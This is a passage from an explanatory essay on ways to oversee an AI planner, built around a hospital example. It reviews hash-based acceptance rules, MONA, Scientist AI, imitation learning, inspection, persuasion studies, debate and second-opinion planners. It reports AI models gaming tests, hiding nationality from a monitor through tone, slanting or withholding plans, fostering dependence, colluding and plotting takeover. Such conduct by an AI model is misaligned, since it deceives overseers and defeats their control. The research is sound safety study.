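In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) uses a random condition for a more modest purpose. He wants it to leave many acceptable answers, rather than exactly one, with almost no chance that any of them serves the planner's ends.

Suppose a million plans would meet the hospital's target, and ten of them would also serve some hidden aim of the planner. Without a safeguard, the planner can propose one of the ten every time. The hospital uses a randomly chosen formula, called a hash function, to assign every possible plan to one of 10,000 groups, and accepts only plans in group 1. About 100 of the million plans should be in that group, and the chance that any of the planner's ten are there is at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The planner has to work harder to find an acceptable plan, but almost certainly can't use any of the ten.

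The method works only if dangerous plans are much rarer than acceptable ones. In the earlier example, 50,000 of the 900,000 sound plans would have left the hospital dependent on the planner. Even if the hospital used so many groups that only one sound plan remained, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that this plan increased dependence. That is much better than a certainty, but no better than picking a sound plan at random. Fischer compares the method, at its strictest, to quantilization.

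He also warns against relaxing the condition when the planner returns nothing. The planner might be holding back an acceptable plan until the groups are large enough to include one it prefers.

A reader objected that an oracle could be dangerous without choosing a harmful plan on purpose. In the reader's example, a laboratory asks for a plan to cure cancer and gets a long list of computing tasks. Every step is sensible, but the plan leaves out the fact that the database needs a new password. Outsiders find the database within hours and copy the oracle, which soon spreads online without its safety training. The oracle could easily have predicted this, but it left out the password because passwords have nothing to do with curing cancer.

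Fischer replied that ordinary accidents and human hackers are easier to guard against than a superintelligent opponent. For instance, the laboratory could keep the oracle off the internet and run the plan on a different machine. He accepted that his method suits only goals for which most acceptable plans don't involve releasing the oracle.

The reader then argued that a single bit of slant might be enough if the oracle could choose between a database that is secure by default and one that is not. Another reader answered that the random condition does not let the planner choose any detail it likes. If two plans remain, it can only pick one whole plan or the other, and they may not differ in the detail that matters. This seems right about the planner's freedom, but it doesn't answer the original point about the password, because if most acceptable plans have the same weakness, a random choice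 will usually have it too.

### MONA: approval instead of later results

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step if it leads to higher rewards later, even if no person understands why the step helped. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method in which later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps.

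The two methods choose each step to maximise different totals:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer's approval of a step is an estimate of how much that step will help later. A system trained on this approval can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgement about what will work rather than from the results of its actions.

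Suppose a planner's first step is to move the rotas onto its own software, and its second is to use its new position to get high ratings. Ordinary training would reward the first step for making the second possible. Under MONA, the first step would earn only the approval an overseer gave it at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of thorough ones.

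In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

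The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's rewrite described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the rewrite included a warning that she had very little disposable income. They then changed only the nationalities throughout the data. The ordinary model's decisions got much worse, while those of the model trained with MONA hardly changed.

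The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored by pushing both blocks into the hole, but the agent trained with MONA did not do this.

These results are good evidence that MONA removes the reward for setting up a later exploit, because nothing else differed between the two methods. But the tasks were small, with the language models taking only two steps, and the researchers designed each task to have a multi-step exploit.

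The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, an unchanging copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the approval depended on the result. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. A hospital that based its approval on next year's accounts could therefore bring back the problem it was trying to remove.

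MONA also doesn't prevent one-step exploits. A model can flatter a user in a single reply, or write a program that contains the expected answer to every test. It can also persuade the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Searching for approval already favours persuasive plans, as experiments by Wen and colleagues found, and MONA makes approval more important. Farquhar and colleagues add that other parts of a model's training may have given it a character that leads it to exploit the reward anyway.

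The method can also rule out good plans. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, where losing some brilliant plans might be worth it to avoid harmful ones that nobody understands.

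### Scientist AI

All these methods leave open the possibility that the planner has goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or protect themselves. As a safer alternative, it proposes a system without goals, which it calls Scientist AI. This system would develop theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. It would not act in the world or try to please anyone.

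Bengio and colleagues suggest two main uses. The system could help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, or act as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do. In the hospital, it might estimate the probability that a planner's proposal would lead to a patient's death, and the hospital could reject any plan whose probability is above a certain limit.

If the design works, it removes the planner's reason to slant its answers, which no penalty on side effects can do. But calling a system "non-agentic" does not guarantee that training will produce one. As with Karnofsky's tool AI, much depends on whether developers can build the components as described, and the paper proposes a design without testing a finished system.

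The hazard from indifferent search also remains. Somebody could draft a million plans, ask the system how likely each is to cut costs by 20%, and keep the one with the highest probability. Even if the system answered every question honestly, that plan could still be the dialysis closure. Asking about deaths as well would help, since an honest and knowledgeable answer would reveal the deaths the closure would cause, but it would not catch a harm that nobody thought to ask about. People could also connect the system to a program that carried out its best-scoring suggestions, as in the paperclip story, and the combination would pursue a goal. As a guardrail, the system would share the weakness of the hospital's inspector, because a strong search may find the harmful plans that the system misses.

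### Imitating human planners

A planner could instead learn to write the plans that people would write. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they argue, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which training discourages.

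They then reply to six arguments against this view. In one, Yudkowsky argues that an imitator must decide what to think about in order to predict accurately. The part of the imitator that makes those decisions would aim to predict well, and might conclude that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this part of the system would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. In its experience, its choices have affected only the calculation it was working on. A model in which they affect nothing else explains everything it has observed, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated one.

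Cohen and Hutter think a learner that favours simple explanations would not add the machinery for choosing between actions, even if it must understand Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people. They point out that choosing between actions means imagining ones the system will not take, while a description of Earth contains only what actually happens there. The system would therefore need extra machinery to work out how each imagined choice would change the computer and then the world.

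Another argument, from Christiano, is that a predictor might assign substantial probability to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data and will later insert well-timed "mistakes" to seize control. Cohen and Hutter reply that data coming directly from a world like ours is a simpler hypothesis than data coming from beings who happen to be copying one.

These replies make the takeover stories look less likely, but they depend on what is simple for a trained network, which is hard to measure. The conclusion also covers only extinction. Like the predictor that wrote a vendor's savings plan, an imitator may still reproduce a human author's slant.

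Imitation reduces the hazard from indifferent search because it returns ordinary human plans at roughly the rate people write them. It is equivalent to quantilization with q equal to 1, where plans are not selected by score. Because its plans are ordinary, imitation may also disappoint. A hospital that wants to save 20% has probably already considered what most human planners would suggest.

Drawing many imitated plans and keeping the cheapest reintroduces the search. If closures save the most money, the hospital could end up with the rare human plan that closes a vital service, much as ranking plans by approval could favour a vendor's plan.

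## Human inspection, follow-up questions and competing planners

The finance director has to decide whether to approve a plan, regardless of how the hospital's planner produced it. The director can read the plan closely, ask questions about it, try it out a little at a time or consult a second planner.

### What a reader can catch

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, discussed the value of inspection with Yudkowsky in November 2021. Shah shared Yudkowsky's worry about the reasoning needed for plans with very large effects, but he thought a system would be safer if it only stated its plans and people carried them out. He argued that a stated plan could cause human extinction only if it was so complicated that those people didn't realise where it was leading, and that a system would need to be more intelligent to write such a plan. Shah thought there was a real chance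 that such precautions would be enough until AI was capable of a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI.

Yudkowsky replied that this is no great improvement if the plans are supposed to be powerful enough to save the world. The plans could be too weak to have enormous consequences, but he said the AI would then be almost useless. His example of a powerful plan is a design for nanomachinery, with megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators to lay trillions of atoms in place. He thinks nobody could check what all the instructions were for.

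He also suspected that optimists avoid specific examples, which lets them imagine a planner supplying recipes for nanomachines when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah responded with specific tasks. An AI could give the parts of a neural network names that people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, because researchers might get better evidence that a system was planning to kill them and still not know how to make it stop.

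The nanomachinery plan is hard to check because nobody could predict from the text what the atoms would do. Length alone does not prevent checking, since a megabyte of plain text is roughly 170,000 words, which one person could read in a couple of days.

Shah is therefore right about plans whose steps have consequences that people already understand. A director who reads that the dialysis unit will close knows roughly what will happen to the patients. A planner could get the closure past a careful reader only by building it out of steps that look harmless separately, or by knowing what that reader tends to miss, as the hostile planner did in the example of a million plans. Yudkowsky is right about plans whose effects depend on a calculation the reader can't do, such as predicting how a new molecule will behave. An indifferent search can return such a plan without any deception, and the reader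 will have no good reason to accept or refuse it.

How hard a plan is to find is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A computer can easily verify a mathematical proof that was extremely hard to find. The fusion generator's danger is easy to miss, even though its instructions are easy to follow.

The two men therefore disagree partly about whether the plans people can understand are powerful enough to be worth having. A hospital can save a lot of money with plans that its staff understand, but Yudkowsky had much larger tasks in mind. Inspection also protects nobody if the selector understands the danger and goes ahead anyway. Ngo, who commented on the exchange, pointed out that plenty of people would willingly use an AI system for something that could destroy the world.

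### When the reader depends on the explanation

A reader who can't check a plan has to rely on what the planner says about it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive an AI's arguments can be. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. AI still changed ratings more than the human persuaders did, moving them about 14 points compared with a control group that chatted about something else. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments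 had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Separately, they made the AI write messages of human length at human speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Shift in opinion compared with unrestricted AI |
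|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

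In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less reassuring about decisions made soon after a conversation, such as when a director signs a contract the same afternoon.

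The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and they knew less about most of the policies than a finance director would know about hospital budgets. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0. We also can't infer from the experiment whether AI systems have goals of their own, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. A search for approval could have the same effect without that instruction, as Wen and colleagues found with much smaller models.

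A hospital could limit its planner to a page of explanation and make the director wait a day before signing. Both measures should weaken a misleading argument from either kind of planner, but the page limit also leaves less room for warnings.

### Follow-up questions

If the director asks an honest indifferent system whether anyone will lose treatment under its plan, it will answer that the dialysis patients will lose theirs, even though the search left them out of its ranking. The difficulty is knowing what to ask, as with the fusion generator.

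Some harms are easy to find by chance. In the earlier example of a side-effect penalty, closing the dialysis unit changed 60 of the 2,000 quantities the hospital tracked. If the director asked about 50 of the 2,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 60 would be 79%. If a plan seriously damaged only one quantity, the chance of finding it would be 2.5%.

The director could ask a broader question, such as "What would I most regret about this plan?", without having to think of dialysis first. But the system must be able to predict what the director would regret. A program that forecasts only spending can't do that. A language model probably can, although its training may have favoured reassuring answers over accurate ones. A system can therefore be indifferent without being honest, and the director needs it to be both for this method to work.

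A planner with its own goals can slant its answers as easily as its plans. If the director asks how hard it would be to go back to manual rotas, the planner could reply that the old procedures are fully documented. That might be true, but the clerks who know how to use them will have taken early retirement. The planner would often do better to leave things out than to lie, because the director might discover a lie and stop using the planner. The most useful questions are ones the director can check without the planner, for instance by talking to the clerks.

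In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge a question after hearing from a single partisan adviser. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies that few people know well. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for one statement over several rounds and answered a judge's questions. It defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

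People chose the true statement 51.3% of the time before the exchange with the adviser and 48.8% of the time after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The exchange did not help them tell good advice from bad. The result can't show whether they trusted the adviser too much or ignored it, because anyone who always believed it would have been right about half the time.

### Carrying out a plan in small steps

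The director could also approve only the first step, watch what happens and keep the option of reversing it. The hospital might start by cancelling one dialysis session a week. Patients and nurses would complain within days, and the director would learn about a harm that nobody had thought to ask about.

This works against an indifferent search if the harm appears quickly and people can repair it. Skipping boiler maintenance might save money for two years before anything breaks. A hospital that took a new step every month would have taken 24 by then. Some steps can't be reversed, such as publishing the design of the fusion generator.

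Yudkowsky made a more extreme objection in his exchange with Shah. He argued that people can't correct a superintelligent system by labelling its mistakes, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes a common example of such a mistake, in which the AI builds nanobots. It argues that even a very intelligent AI can't learn without data, so designing an entirely new kind of nanobot would take many new experiments, and each would give people a chance to notice something wrong and stop it. The essay accepts that there may be easier ways to kill nearly everyone, such as a pandemic or nuclear war.

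A planner with its own goals can choose the order of the steps. Suppose it moves a hospital's ten wards onto its software one at a time, and one of the ten rota clerks retires after each move. The director could easily go back after the first ward. After the ninth, only one clerk would be left to train replacements, although no single move looked hard to reverse. The planner might also do excellent work on the first nine wards, because good results would be the quickest way to get the tenth.

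The director could make one ward return to manual rotas for a week every few months, just as hospitals already test their backup generators by switching them on. This would show whether the hospital could still go back, so the director wouldn't have to rely on the planner's forecast. It would also reveal growing dependence on the planner, whether the planner intended it or the cheapest plan happened to create it.

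### How debate is supposed to work

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a second AI to find the awkward questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges who is right. Developers reward the winner and penalize the loser, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

In the hospital, a debate might go as follows:

1. The planner claims that no patient will lose treatment.
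2. Its opponent replies that the dialysis patients will.
3. The planner says that they can go to the hospital in the next town.
4. The opponent says that the other hospital has no free places.
5. The director phones the other hospital.

The director settles the argument by checking one small fact. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, three rounds of debate narrow 1,000 basic claims down to one. Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with limited computing power can use such a debate to settle problems far too large to work through alone. The proof assumes that the judge answers the small questions correctly and that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems lack.

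The first of these assumptions causes the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hundreds of hard ones, with a mistake somewhere among them that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but loses because they can't point to the error. This also happened in experiments, though nobody set out to produce it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has buried an error that neither side can find, the estimator can still win by giving low probabilities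 to many of the claims, because the prover won't reliably be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a plan is safe only if 100 independent claims are all true. If the estimator rates each claim at 99% instead of 100%, the chance that they are all true falls to 37%, so the method would reject the argument even if it were correct. Erring towards rejection is sensible when a plan may be dangerous, but some good plans would fail too. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, caused by their definition of stability.

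Against an indifferent search, debate has a clear advantage over follow-up questions, because the opponent can raise dialysis even if the director would never have thought of it. But the two sides have to debate something close to whether the director would approve of the plan after learning everything relevant about it. If the question is only whether the plan will cut spending by 20%, the true answer is yes, and the opponent gains nothing by mentioning the patients.

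Debate between planners with their own goals relies on them caring more about winning than about any goal they share. If both want the hospital to become dependent on AI, they might not mention that a plan would cause this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

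### What debate has achieved in experiments

Carro and colleagues also tested debate, using the same pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, whereas the single adviser produced no improvement. They were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Groups using weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

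Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. When several copies of similar AI judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. A hospital that replaced its director with a committee of AI judges would therefore need to test that committee first.

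People and models in these experiments only judged debates. Training with debate puts more pressure on the judge, because the debaters learn what wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), including Shah, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge.

In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. The reward kept rising, but the solutions eventually became less accurate because the model had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

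At its best, the ordinary version solved 72.6% of new problems and the debate version 74.7%. A model trained with a reward for correct answers, a reward unavailable for most real tasks, reached 77.3%. The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak with more training instead of declining. This would matter to someone training a planner for a hospital, who would have no answer key to show when to stop.

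When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the ordinary model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this. In another test, they used prompts to make the model misaligned. Training still improved its accuracy, and debate again did better than the ordinary version. This is encouraging about the second source of harm, though a goal learned in training might be harder to override than one set by a prompt, and could survive wherever following it doesn't reduce reward.

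The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. They think debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge by default without a restriction like this, but they accept that a critic with so few words can't always explain a subtle mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human listeners are similarly swayed by sheer quantity.

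Debaters could eventually become too capable for the judge to assess reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four contests as the stronger system improved.

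### A second planner

A simpler precaution is to ask two planners for separate proposals and compare them. Suppose each planner slants its plan in the same direction 10% of the time. If their slants are independent, both plans are slanted 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. But if the second plan is slanted in 60% of the cases where the first one is, both are slanted 10% × 60% = 6% of the time.

The overlap also makes a problem harder to notice, because a director has less reason to look closely at two similar proposals than at two different ones. The table assumes that the planners agree unless exactly one of them is slanted.

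| | Independent planners | Second shares the first's slant 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both slanted | 1% | 6% |
| Only one slanted | 18% | 8% |
| Neither slanted | 81% | 86% |
| Chance of slant when the two agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When independent planners agree, the director's risk falls from 10% to 1.2%. When the overlapping planners agree, it falls only to 6.5%, and they disagree less than half as often as the independent ones.

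Nobody has checked these figures for slant, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies.

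This 60% can't be used in the calculation above, which depends on the chance that the second planner goes wrong when the first does. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Their results do show that choosing a model from another company is not enough to make the second opinion independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for chance agreement. With only two possible outcomes it becomes:

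k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A k of 0 means two models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The overlapping planners in the table agree 92% of the time, while independent planners would agree 82% of the time, so k is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

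They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A second planner might therefore be too generous when reviewing the first one's plan if the two are similar.

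Similar planners may also leave out the same options. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of this agreement is presumably justified, because some people suit a job better than others. But if every model underrated a good plan, the director would never see it, however many planners the hospital consulted.

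These studies concern mistakes, and slant may follow a different pattern. Two models from rival companies might each favour their own developer, as some Claude models did in the tests by Betley and colleagues. The director could then learn something by comparing them, but both might still favour plans that use more AI. Planners with their own goals could also coordinate, so the hospital would have to keep them apart. That may be difficult, as OpenAI found with its agents in July 2026.

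### Several planners with the same bad criterion

Even independent planners don't help if the hospital gives them all the same faulty criterion. Suppose five indifferent searches each look for the plan with the lowest spending next year, and each has an 80% chance of finding the dialysis closure. All five return it about a third of the time. Their agreement is good evidence that the closure would minimize next year's spending, but no evidence about whether the hospital should carry it out.

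Adding planners strengthens the search without improving its objective. If the director keeps the cheapest of the five proposals, the chance of ending up with the closure rises from 80% to 99.97%, because only one of the five searches has to find it.

The hospital would do better to give the planners different tasks. One could look for savings, and another, not told to save anything, could list everyone who would be worse off under each proposal. The dialysis patients would then appear on a list that the director had to read before signing. The second planner could still miss harms it couldn't predict, and if it had goals of its own, it could leave out harms it wanted to happen.
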